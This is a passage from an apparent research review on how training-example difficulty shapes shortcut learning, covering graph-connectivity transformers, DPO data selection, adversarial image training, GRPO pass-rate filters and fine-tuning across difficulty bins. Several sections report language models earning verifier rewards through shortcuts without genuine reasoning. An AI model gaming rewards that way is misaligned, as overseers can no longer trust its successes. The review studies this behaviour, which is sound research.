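These ratios compare equal numbers of examples, but the training set had nine agreeing examples for each conflicting one. After adjusting for this, the two groups pulled about equally hard in the one-layer model (8.8/9 ≈ 1), as one would expect of a model stuck between them. In the two-layer model, the conflicting examples pulled nearly twice as hard (16.8/9 ≈ 1.9). But most of the two-layer runs had already learned the intended rule by then, so the higher ratio could be a result of learning that rule rather than its cause. Chou and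 Hoang acknowledge that they have only correlations and didn't intervene on the mechanism directly.

The benefit also depended on the difficulty of the task. With integers below 11 instead of 20, the two-layer, two-head model learned the intended rule in all 10 runs at every mixture, including an even split, so a balanced training set was a problem only when the rule was hard to learn. With a stronger penalty on large parameters, 21 of 30 runs at 90% learned the rule, but 15 of them later reverted to something close to the shortcut.

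Chou and Hoang also tested a version with three possible answers and the first integer as the shortcut. The two-layer, two-head model succeeded in 28 of 30 runs when the shortcut agreed with the correct answer in 15% of training examples. It succeeded in none at 33%, where the shortcut is uninformative, and in 27 at 50%. So a training set made up mostly of conflicting examples can work well, at least while some agreeing ones remain. Chou and Hoang didn't train on conflicting examples alone.

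The evidence that a second layer helps is the weakest part of the result. When the shortcut in the three-answer task was the largest integer, a one-layer model succeeded in 15 of 30 runs, and no two-layer model succeeded in more than 8. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that greater depth made models rely more on easily extracted features, even when other features predicted the label better. That finding and the advantage of a second layer could both hold if deeper models adopt a shortcut sooner but are also better able to learn a second rule later, given enough training.

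## When examples are too hard for the model

A model may be too small to apply the intended rule to some of its training examples. It can then lower its loss on them only by memorising them or using a shortcut, so these hard examples can teach the shortcut that filtering is supposed to remove. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, worked out how this happens for a task where they could calculate the model's limit exactly.

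### Finding connected nodes

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. The model has to decide, for every pair of nodes, whether a path of edges connects them. Its input is the adjacency matrix *A*, which has a 1 for every pair joined by an edge, a 1 for each node paired with itself, and 0 elsewhere.

The intended rule is to multiply *A* by itself repeatedly. The entry for two nodes in *A*<sup>*k*</sup> counts the walks of *k* steps between them, where a step may stay at the same node. The entry is therefore above zero exactly when the nodes are at most *k* edges apart. In a chain of four nodes, *A*<sup>2</sup> links the first node to the third, and *A*<sup>3</sup> links it to the fourth.

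The shortcut uses only each node's degree (its number of edges) and predicts that two nodes are connected if both have high degrees. This often works on random graphs, where high-degree nodes tend to belong to the same large connected component.

Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on a billion random graphs with 20 nodes, joining each pair of nodes with probability 0.08. They counted a graph as solved only if the model was right about every pair. The model solved almost all new graphs generated the same way, but almost none that consisted of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques (groups in which every node is joined to every other). Changing the training settings and adding layers didn't help.

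### Why the limit triples with each layer

To find out what such a model can compute, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer. Its internal state *h* starts as two blocks side by side, the identity matrix *I* and the adjacency matrix *A*. Each layer keeps the old state and appends

(1/*n*) ReLU(*hWh*<sup>T</sup>) *h*,

where *n* is the number of nodes, *W* holds the layer's weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If *W* is the identity matrix, a block containing *A*<sup>*m*</sup> produces *A*<sup>*m*</sup> × *A*<sup>*m*</sup> × *A*<sup>*m*</sup> = *A*<sup>3*m*</sup>. One layer therefore reaches nodes 3 edges apart, two layers reach 9 and three reach 27.

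A graph's diameter is the largest distance between any two of its connected nodes. With *L* layers, the simplified model can solve every graph of diameter up to 3<sup>*L*</sup>, which Ye and colleagues call its capacity. They also prove that it can't go further, assuming that no weight is negative and that the graph has at least (7/3) × 3<sup>*L*</sup> + 2 nodes, or 23 for two layers. The proof has two cases:

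- If some layer wrongly links two separate pieces of a graph, later layers can't cancel the mistake, because they only add non-negative numbers. It is then possible to build a graph that preserves the mistake and also contains a path of 3<sup>*L*</sup> + 1 edges.
- If no layer ever makes such a mistake, information travels at most three times as far with each layer. The model then misses the connection between two nodes 3<sup>*L*</sup> + 1 edges apart.

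Trained models had the same limit even when their weights could be negative. Two-layer versions were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer versions on pairs up to 27 edges apart, but both were unreliable beyond those distances. A standard two-layer transformer was also reliable only up to 9 edges. The ends of a ten-node chain are 9 edges apart, so the model that failed on the two chains was capable of solving them.

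### An algorithmic part and a heuristic part

Renaming the nodes of a graph doesn't change which ones are connected. If every layer respects this symmetry and has no negative weights, each layer's weights split into blocks, and each block is a multiple of the identity matrix plus a multiple of *J*, the all-ones matrix. The trained weights in Ye and colleagues' experiments came close to this form, although the researchers didn't impose it.

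The identity part is algorithmic. In the first layer, it can compute *A* × *A*, which counts the neighbours two nodes share. The *J* part is heuristic because *AJA* gives every pair of nodes the product of their degrees, wherever they are in the graph. The table shows both values for the test graphs, counting each node as its own neighbour.

| Pair of nodes | Connected? | Shared neighbours | Product of degrees |
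|---|---|---|---|
| In the same clique | yes | 10 | 100 |
| In different cliques | no | 0 | 100 |
| Side by side in the middle of a chain | yes | 2 | 9 |
| At the two ends of one chain | yes | 0 | 4 |
| At the ends of different chains | no | 0 | 4 |

A second layer lets the algorithmic part tell the last two rows apart. The product of the degrees stays the same for both.

### What each graph teaches

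The model turns its score *z* for a pair into a probability φ = 1 − e<sup>−α*z*</sup> that the two nodes are connected, where α is a positive constant. Raising the score of an unconnected pair increases the loss at a rate of α. Raising the score of a connected pair reduces it at a rate of

α(1 − φ)/φ.

With α = 1, this reward is 0.11 at φ = 0.9, 1 at φ = 0.5 and 99 at φ = 0.01.

On graphs within capacity, the algorithmic part soon brings φ close to 1 for connected pairs. Training on those pairs then does almost nothing to strengthen the heuristic part, while training on unconnected pairs weakens it if it raises their scores. The algorithmic part can't raise φ for a connected pair beyond capacity, so φ stays low and the pair keeps pushing the model strongly towards using degrees. At φ = 0.01, the push from one such pair offsets the opposite push from 99 unconnected pairs whose scores rise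 by the same amount.

Ye and colleagues prove that graphs within the model's capacity strengthen the algorithmic part. Those with separate pieces also weaken the heuristic part if the penalties outweigh the rewards. Single-piece graphs beyond that capacity strengthen the heuristic part. When the penalties outweigh the rewards on average over the whole training distribution, the heuristic part ends at zero.

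The theorem assumes this balance of penalties and rewards rather than deriving it from the share of beyond-capacity graphs, so it can't predict the share at which the shortcut takes over. Random graphs as sparse as those in the first experiment are also nearly always disconnected, with about four isolated nodes on average. For beyond-capacity graphs like these, the outcome depends on the balance.

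Some hard examples agree with the shortcut, which is a problem for the argument that hard examples mostly conflict with it. In a graph with only one piece, "connected" is the right answer for every pair of nodes, including pairs too far apart for the algorithmic part of the model to reach. A distant pair of well-linked nodes is therefore hard for a model that multiplies matrices, even though the shortcut gives the right answer. A filter that used such a model as its reference would keep these graphs and discard the ones that teach the intended rule.

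### Training only on graphs within reach

Ye and colleagues tested a remedy that is the opposite of hard-example filtering. They removed the graphs that were beyond the model's capacity and trained on the rest. In a simplified one-layer model with a capacity of 3, this raised the algorithmic part's share of the weights to nearly 100%. Ordinary training had left the weights a mixture of both parts.

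Training still had to include the hardest graphs within the model's capacity. When the largest diameter in training was 2, the one-layer model solved the shorter test chains but not the longer ones. With a limit of 3 it did well on both, and with a limit of 4 it did poorly on both. A small share of graphs beyond the model's capacity did no harm, and the model still solved the two-chain graphs perfectly as long as the algorithmic part made up more than about 90% of the weights.

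The remedy also worked for the standard two-layer transformer. After training only on graphs of diameter 9 or less, the model generalised to the two chains and did better on the two cliques.

Capacity doesn't explain everything. A graph with 20 nodes has a diameter of at most 19, which is within the capacity of a three-layer model, yet adding layers to the original transformer hadn't helped. Ye and colleagues point to the need for training graphs right at the model's limit, which a deeper model would lack here. But that doesn't fully explain why the deeper model also failed on chains with a diameter of only 9.

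### Shortcuts on hard mathematics problems

Natural tasks have no equivalent of graph diameter, and nobody knows a language model's capacity in advance. The theory also covers only models that answer in one pass, but current language models can write out intermediate steps, which extends what they can compute.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) offers a closer comparison. It examined reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a model attempts a problem several times and gets a reward for each correct final answer. The researchers trained on one problem at a time, using ten easy, ten medium and ten hard ones. Training on easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some hard problems also improved it, but many lowered it sharply, sometimes to below the starting level.

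The rewards on the harmful problems often came from shortcuts. On one geometry problem, the model simply gave the correct answer, 40, without any of the necessary reasoning. The training method can amplify such luck, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. One success in eight attempts gets a weight of about 2.6, while each success gets a weight of 1 when half the attempts succeed. (A problem with no successes gives no reward signal at all.)

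*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found a similar pattern in logic tasks where models had to work out a general rule. Models earned the reward without giving a genuine rule mostly on medium and hard tasks, and smaller models did so more often. These results fit the idea that models turn to shortcuts when a task exceeds their abilities, but neither study could measure ability independently of success.

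### Difficult preference examples

Developers also train language models on human or automated preferences. Each example has a prompt, a preferred response *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected response *y*<sub>l</sub>. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, the model π learns to favour the preferred response more than its starting version π<sub>0</sub> did. The size of this change is the reward gap

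*g* = β [ log(π(*y*<sub>w</sub>)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>)) − log(π(*y*<sub>l</sub>)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>)) ],

where β is a constant, and the loss is log(1 + e<sup>−*g*</sup>). A gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, a gap of 0 gives 0.69 and a gap of −2 gives 2.13.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, used this loss to measure difficulty. They split the data in half, trained a reference model on each half and scored the other half with it. They did this three times and averaged the scores. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.92 to 0.93 with how late in training a model learned to tell the two responses apart.

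They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two preference datasets, using either all the examples or only the easiest 50% or 60%. They measured how often a reward model scored the trained model's responses higher than GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts. All four models did better on both datasets without the difficult examples. On UltraFeedback, the larger dataset, including the difficult half lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Presenting the easy examples in order of difficulty was about as good as shuffling them, so the benefit came mainly from leaving the difficult ones out.

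Gao and colleagues tested three other explanations on one of the models:

- **Wrong labels.** They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the most difficult 40% of examples. Performance still dropped.
- **Distribution shift.** The model might have forgotten the easy examples when the data changed to difficult ones. They mixed randomly chosen examples into every batch, but this didn't help.
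- **Learning rate.** Neither a higher nor a lower rate prevented the drop.

The first test was crude because it swapped all the difficult labels. If a quarter of them were wrong, it would correct that quarter and spoil the rest. But a more selective test supports the same conclusion. Swapping only the labels that a separate reward model classified as wrong raised one model's win rate from 12.5% to 13.1%, far less than removing the difficult half did. The table compares these methods on standard benchmarks after training on UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both compare a model's responses with those of a version of GPT-4, and the length-controlled score corrects for a preference for long responses.

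| Model and training method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all examples | 12.5% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B, suspect labels swapped | 13.1% | 15.4% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B, easiest half | 28.9% | 27.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, all examples | 15.5% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, suspect labels swapped | 15.9% | 19.1% | 16.2% |
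| Llama-3-8B, easiest half | 25.3% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

Part of the gain in the raw win rate may come from longer responses, which this method tends to produce, but the length-controlled scores also improved by 7 to 12 points.

The best evidence that capacity matters comes from comparing models of different sizes. Training worked best on 64% of the data for a 3-billion-parameter model and on 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter model also did better with its own difficulty ranking than with one from a 3-billion-parameter model. Gao and colleagues showed that difficult examples made responses worse overall, but they didn't identify a shortcut that those examples taught, so their result is less specific than the one for graphs.

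Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached the opposite conclusion. They kept the 10% of examples with the smallest reward gaps. A smaller gap means a higher loss, so Gao and colleagues would remove examples like these first. Across four datasets, including UltraFeedback, this selection beat five other methods and did better than the full data in more than 67.5% of comparisons.

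One difference is that Qi and colleagues scored the examples with a separate model that had already been through preference training, so an example near that model's limit isn't necessarily near the limit of the model being trained. But the two teams also used different training data and tests, and no experiment has isolated why their results disagree.

Some difficult pairs are mislabelled, as in SNLI. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) describes a mislabelled pair with a gap of −5.5, which both teams' measures would rank as very difficult.

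### Hard images in adversarial training

Unlike adversarial data collection, in which people write new examples, adversarial training of image classifiers alters existing images. An algorithm makes tiny changes to each training image that increase the model's loss as much as possible, and the model trains on the altered image. The model often overfits, so its accuracy on altered test images, called robust accuracy, falls late in training.

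Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, traced the fall in test performance to hard images. They ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by average loss during training, then trained an 18-layer network on the 10,000 easiest, a random 10,000 or the 10,000 hardest. Test performance didn't decline with the easiest images. It declined with the random ones, and it stayed close to chance with the hardest, even after longer training or with a different optimiser.

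Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ran a similar comparison with ordinary training alongside:

| Training images | Ordinary training, normal test images | Adversarial training, normal test images | Adversarial training, altered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.5% | 61.6% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

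In ordinary training, the hardest images were almost as useful as the easiest. When the task became more demanding, training on the same hard images barely improved test accuracy above the 10% expected by chance.

The network can still fit hard images by memorising them. Robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images reached up to 100% when Lee and colleagues included them in adversarial training, but was 0% when they were left out. In contrast, the network got many of the 5,000 easiest images right without having trained on them. Some of the hardest images are also ambiguous or mislabelled, and the network could fit these only by memorising them.

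Liu, Huang and colleagues prove a related result for a linear classifier. In their model, the data come from several groups, and *r* measures how far apart the two classes are in a group, so a small *r* means hard examples. If the classifier trains only on a group with separation *r*, its error rate on altered inputs from the whole mixture is

Σ *p*<sub>*k*</sub> Φ(*r*<sub>*k*</sub> *g*(*r*) − ε).

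Here *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of group *k*, *r*<sub>*k*</sub> is its separation, ε is the size of the alteration and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. The function *g*(*r*) increases with *r*, so training on easier data gives a lower error rate.

Suppose one test group has a separation of 3, and *g* is 0.8 after training on easy data and 0.5 after training on hard data. With no alteration, the error rates are 0.8% and 6.7%. With ε = 1, they are 8.1% and 30.9%, so the gap grows from 6 percentage points to 23. The theorem assumes that a linear boundary can separate the training data perfectly even after the alterations.

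When Lee and colleagues removed the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set, robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.4%, but accuracy on normal images fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Robust accuracy stopped improving once they had removed about 20% of the images, though the exact point depended on the size of the alterations. They therefore recommend keeping all the images and training the network to be less certain about the harder ones. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that hard images could still improve robust accuracy if training stopped early enough.

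## Selecting by difficulty when training language models

In the graph and preference experiments, models improved when researchers removed examples that were too hard for them. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often remove both the problems the model almost always solves and those it almost never solves. They do this mainly to avoid using computation on problems that leave the model unchanged, and removing shortcuts is at most a side effect.

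### Why a group needs both successes and failures

As in the earlier experiments on mathematics problems, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, rewards correct final answers and compares each attempt with others at the same problem. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, minus the group's average reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

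Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The table shows the advantages before any division by the standard deviation.

| Successes in eight attempts | Average reward | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
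| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same is true if all eight succeed.

For a model that solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

1 − *p*<sup>8</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>.

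| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% |
| 12.5% or 87.5% | 66% |
| 25% or 75% | 90% |
| 50% | 99% |

The formula treats easy and hard problems alike, so by itself it gives no reason to prefer hard ones. But training usually raises pass rates, so a problem that starts at 25% stays useful for longer than one that starts at 75%, which may soon approach 100% and stop contributing.

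### What a pass-rate filter keeps

When the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model from 2025, it kept only problems with pass rates between 12.5% and 50%, which is one to four successes in eight attempts. The upper limit works like hard-example filtering because it removes problems the model already does well on. The lower limit removes problems the model never solves, which a filter that keeps the model's errors would retain.

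The lower limit also protects against bad labels. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a capable model will rarely match it, so the problem's pass rate will usually be close to zero and the filter will discard it. In the NLI experiments, by contrast, keeping the examples the model got wrong raised the proportion of mislabelled ones.

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a pass rate. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, it has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts, and the filter then discards the problem. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, it has about a 40% chance of succeeding on only one to four attempts, and the filter then keeps the problem.

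A bigger limitation is that the pass rate doesn't show how the model got its correct answers. If the model guesses at random on a question with four options, its true pass rate is 25%, and the question has an 87% chance of passing INTELLECT-2's filter. The filter removes questions that a shortcut almost always solves, but it keeps many that a shortcut sometimes solves.

A model can learn the shortcut from such questions. Suppose it reasons properly on half of its attempts and uses the shortcut on the other half, and the shortcut gives the right answer 40% of the time. The table compares two problems, and its last two columns show the average advantage in a large group.

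| Problem | Proper reasoning succeeds | Shortcut succeeds | Pass rate | Advantage of reasoning | Advantage of shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 90% | 40% | 65% | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Harder | 10% | 40% | 25% | −0.15 | +0.15 |

Training on the easier problem makes proper reasoning more common, but a filter with limits of 12.5% and 50% would discard it. The filter would keep the harder problem, and training on that one makes the shortcut more common.

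These numbers are invented, but they fit the earlier results from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* and the graph experiments, where shortcuts were also mainly a problem on harder examples. In each case, it matters whether the shortcut succeeds more often than the model's best attempt at the intended rule. A pass rate counts both kinds of success, so developers would have to inspect the reasoning behind successful attempts to tell them apart.

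### Reinforcement learning on the hardest tenth

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, tested how much the choice of training problems matters. Before training, they measured each model's pass rate on every problem over five or ten attempts. They then trained each model with GRPO on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, a medium-difficulty tenth or a random tenth, with the same number of updates each time.

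One task was GSM8K, which has 7,473 school-level arithmetic problems for training. The other was tracking seven objects through a series of swaps. The table shows the change in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Task and model | Easiest | Medium | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
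| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |
| Object tracking, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Object tracking, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Object tracking, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

Training on the hardest tenth of the problems gave the best result in every row. On GSM8K, however, it beat training on a random tenth by only 1 to 5 points, while training on the easiest tenth was up to 27 points worse than random. The GSM8K results therefore most clearly support avoiding training only on problems the model already solves. The advantage over random selection was larger for object tracking, at 4 to 15 points, but that task had only 125 training problems, so each model trained on about 12.

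The differences largely follow from how often a group contained both successes and failures. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this happened in 34% of updates with the hardest problems, compared with 25% for medium problems, 19% for random ones and 4% for the easiest. Across all the runs, this share accounted for about two thirds of the variation in improvement. Llama-3.1-8B started out much weaker than the other models, so even its easiest problems gave mixed groups in 21% of updates, and the choice of training problems mattered little.

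The pass rates in this experiment were measured before training, so they became outdated as the model improved. In *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead select problems of moderate difficulty during training and reuse recent attempts. Pikus and colleagues report that this method reached its performance targets 25% to 65% faster than standard GRPO.

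### Did the models still solve easy problems?

A second experiment by Pikus and colleagues comes closer to ordinary hard-example filtering. They took 1,000 GSM8K problems and divided them by whether the model's pass rate was below 25%. Between 34% and 41% of the problems fell below that line, depending on the model. GSM8K test accuracy after training was:

| Training problems | Phi-4 | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
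|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate below 25% | 92% | 84% | 86% |
| Pass rate of 25% or more | 80% | 70% | 72% |
| All 1,000 | 85% | 77% | 85% |

Removing the easier problems improved accuracy on an unfiltered test set for all three models, by 7 points for two and 1 point for the third. The opposite happened in question answering, where BERT did worse on ordinary questions after training only on questions that a model had answered incorrectly.

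The scores also put a lower limit on accuracy on easier problems, if the test set has the same mix of difficulty as the training set. For Phi-4, about 34% of test problems would then be hard and 66% easier. Even if Phi-4 solved every hard problem, it would need to solve 88% of the easier ones to reach 92% overall. The same calculation gives at least 73% for Qwen3-4B and 78% for Qwen3-8B. Training on hard problems therefore didn't cause accuracy on easier ones to collapse. The study reports only overall scores, so a smaller decline is still possible.

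The results were less consistent on object tracking. Qwen3-4B reached 73% accuracy when trained only on the problems with low pass rates, compared with 66% when trained on all the problems. Qwen3-8B did better with all the problems, scoring 84% versus 81% with only the hard ones. The hard sets had only 37 and 13 problems, respectively.

The only test from another source was AIME 2025-I, a set of 15 competition problems. Pikus and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts was correct. Qwen3-4B solved five problems (33.3%) before training, six (40.0%) after training on the hardest tenth of GSM8K, and four (26.7%) after training on the medium tenth. These differences are too small to support a claim about out-of-distribution performance. Because AIME problems are much harder than GSM8K problems, the test also wouldn't reveal a failure on easier inputs.

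Training on hard problems may make answers to easy ones needlessly long, as well as affecting their accuracy. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified a bias in GRPO that can make responses longer, especially incorrect ones. Models make more incorrect attempts at hard problems, so training on them could strengthen this effect. Testing this would require comparing response lengths on easy problems after training on easy, random and hard sets.

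Hard problems also seem to be less useful for very small models. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* applied GRPO to models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems. Training only on easier problems gave the same accuracy at every difficulty level as training on the full dataset, with about 45% of the training steps. GRPO didn't reliably improve performance on the hardest problems. One would expect this if a small model almost never solves them, because most groups would then contain only failures.

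### Easy training data and hard tests

Before these reinforcement learning experiments, researchers had asked whether models need hard training data at all. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) were interested in problems too difficult for people to label reliably. If models trained on easy examples could solve hard ones, developers wouldn't need to label the hard ones.

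They used school science questions, high school and college STEM questions, general-knowledge trivia and GSM8K. Most of their difficulty measures were based on people, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. On GSM8K, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones took six to eleven. Their main model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They gave it eight or ten worked examples in its prompt, trained a simple classifier on its internal representations, or fine-tuned a small set of added parameters. The last two methods used 160 training examples.

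Their main measure compares three accuracies, all on hard test questions:

share of gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none).

Here "easy" and "hard" are the accuracies after training on easy and hard examples, and "none" is the accuracy without any examples. If a model scores 50% without examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, easy examples recover 80% of the gap between "none" and "hard".

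The share of the gap recovered was usually between 70% and 100%, but it fell when the training questions were very easy. On college STEM questions, worked examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap, and examples from third-grade science recovered 57%. Easy data could work better than hard data when the hard data had more labelling errors. On the STEM questions, a classifier trained on easy examples with 10% of the labels wrong did better on the hard test than one trained on hard examples with 20% wrong.

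Hase and colleagues think the examples mostly bring out knowledge the model already had from pretraining, which would explain why so few examples are enough and why their difficulty matters so little. It would also limit the conclusion, since a model without the relevant skill couldn't acquire it this way.

The main results cover training on easy data and testing on hard data, which is the reverse of the problem with hard-example filtering. The GSM8K results give weak evidence about that problem. Fine-tuning on easy problems was less effective than fine-tuning on hard ones for the hard test, but the two were equally effective for the full test. The model trained on hard problems must therefore have done worse than the other on the easier part of the test.

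### Training on one level of difficulty at a time

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested generalization both from easy to hard questions and from hard to easy, using finer divisions of difficulty. They estimated the difficulty of every question in six datasets from public leaderboard results, which covered more than 4,000 language models per dataset.

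Their method comes from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and chooses the values that best fit the observed answers if the probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − β)</sup>).

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. Using a random quarter of the models gave almost the same ranking of the questions, so the results don't depend on a few unusual models. This reduces a problem with earlier filters, which often selected examples that were hard only for their reference model.

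Questions that are hard for models are often easy for people. For example, a third-grade science question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest tenth of its dataset, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models on GSM8K (0.49) but hardly at all on MATH (−0.08).

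Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten equal bins by difficulty. They fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. They compared the results with each model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

Models improved most on bins close in difficulty to the one they had trained on. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below the baseline. For example, after training on the easiest bin of MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, Qwen2.5-14B did well on other easy bins, but its performance declined from about the middle of the difficulty range onwards.

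On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, fine-tuning models on the hardest bins of questions made them worse at easy questions than they were before fine-tuning. This is the most direct evidence from current language models that training only on hard examples can hurt performance on easier ones.

The pattern varied across datasets and models. On ARC, a set of school science questions, fine-tuning on any one bin barely changed accuracy on the others. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer between bins, but the Llama models showed almost none. Mislabelled questions are unlikely to explain the results, at least on GSM8K, where the researchers found only five in the hardest bin, less than 4% of its questions.

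### What the bins leave unresolved

The bins may differ in more than difficulty. BIG-Bench Hard combines 23 kinds of task, and if some kinds are much harder for models than others, the easiest and hardest bins will contain different tasks. Training on the hardest bin could then hurt performance on the easiest because the tasks differ. A similar shift happened in adversarial question writing, where people learned to avoid the names and dates that made questions easy for models. Dividing each task into its own ten bins would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of changing tasks.

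Fine-tuning itself can also lower performance below the baseline. When Kordi and colleagues first trained on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model got worse, so they replaced those solutions with correct ones written by the models. They did not compare the bins with random sets of the same size, which would show how much harm fine-tuning does without selection by difficulty.

That harm can be large, as Stacey and colleagues found when they fine-tuned two models on 10,000 ordinary SNLI pairs:

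| Model | SNLI | Harder outside tests | Easier outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.0% → 92.5% | 64.8% → 59.6% | 83.0% → 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.4% → 92.6% | 76.9% → 65.9% | 79.2% → 81.4% |

Both models improved on SNLI and got worse on the harder outside tests, though nobody had selected the training pairs for difficulty. Measuring what selection adds to this effect requires comparing training sets. Kordi and colleagues' comparison between bins provides some evidence of that kind, because the losses grew with the distance in difficulty.

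The training method may explain part of the disagreement with Pikus and colleagues. GRPO reinforces answers the model produced, while ordinary fine-tuning trains it to imitate answers someone else supplied. The trouble with the MATH solutions suggests that unfamiliar answers can themselves harm the model. No study has yet trained the same model on the same bins with both methods.

Kordi and colleagues suggest that the human-based difficulty measures used by Hase and colleagues overestimate transfer, because many questions that people find hard are easy for models. The amount of training probably matters too. A few worked examples in a prompt don't change the model's parameters, whereas Kordi and colleagues updated every parameter over five passes through each bin.

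The size of the training set may also matter. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* found that the best level of difficulty depends on how much data there is. Kordi and colleagues' bins ranged from about 76 to about 1,200 questions, depending on the dataset, so size may explain some of the differences in their results across datasets.

Two earlier studies cited by Kordi and colleagues also disagree. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* (2024) found that hard training data made models more consistent in solving related easier problems. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) found that models did best when the training and test questions were equally difficult.

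### Complex examples without selecting errors

The NLI experiments with GPT-4o-mini provide ways to make training data harder without just collecting a model's errors. The uncertain pairs, which helped more than the misclassified ones, resemble problems with a moderate pass rate, because the model has some chance of getting them right.

The average for misclassified pairs hides large changes on individual tests. Stacey and colleagues report these accuracies, averaged over five runs:

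| Outside test | No replacement | Random pairs | Misclassified pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA-NLI (cause and effect) | 56.2% | 56.5% | 62.9% |
| INLI (implied meanings) | 61.4% | 60.6% | 56.9% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 55.4% | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SciTail (science) | 72.6% | 69.6% | 67.5% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 71.2% | 71.2% | 71.9% |

Training on misclassified pairs raised accuracy by almost 7 points on COPA-NLI but lowered it by about 3 to 5 points on three other tests. On SciTail, random replacements alone lowered accuracy by 3 points, so only about 2 points of the decline there came from choosing misclassified pairs. A study that used just one of these tests could have concluded either that selecting a model's errors helps or that it hurts.

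Stacey and colleagues also built harder examples from existing ones. SNLI has several hypotheses for each premise, so they joined three hypotheses that shared a premise into one. The combined hypothesis is a contradiction if any part contradicts the premise, neutral if no part contradicts it but at least one is neutral, and an entailment only if every part is entailed. Nobody has to label the new examples, because their labels follow from the original ones, but one wrong label among the three can make the combined label wrong. On the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, these examples changed accuracy by half a point or less.

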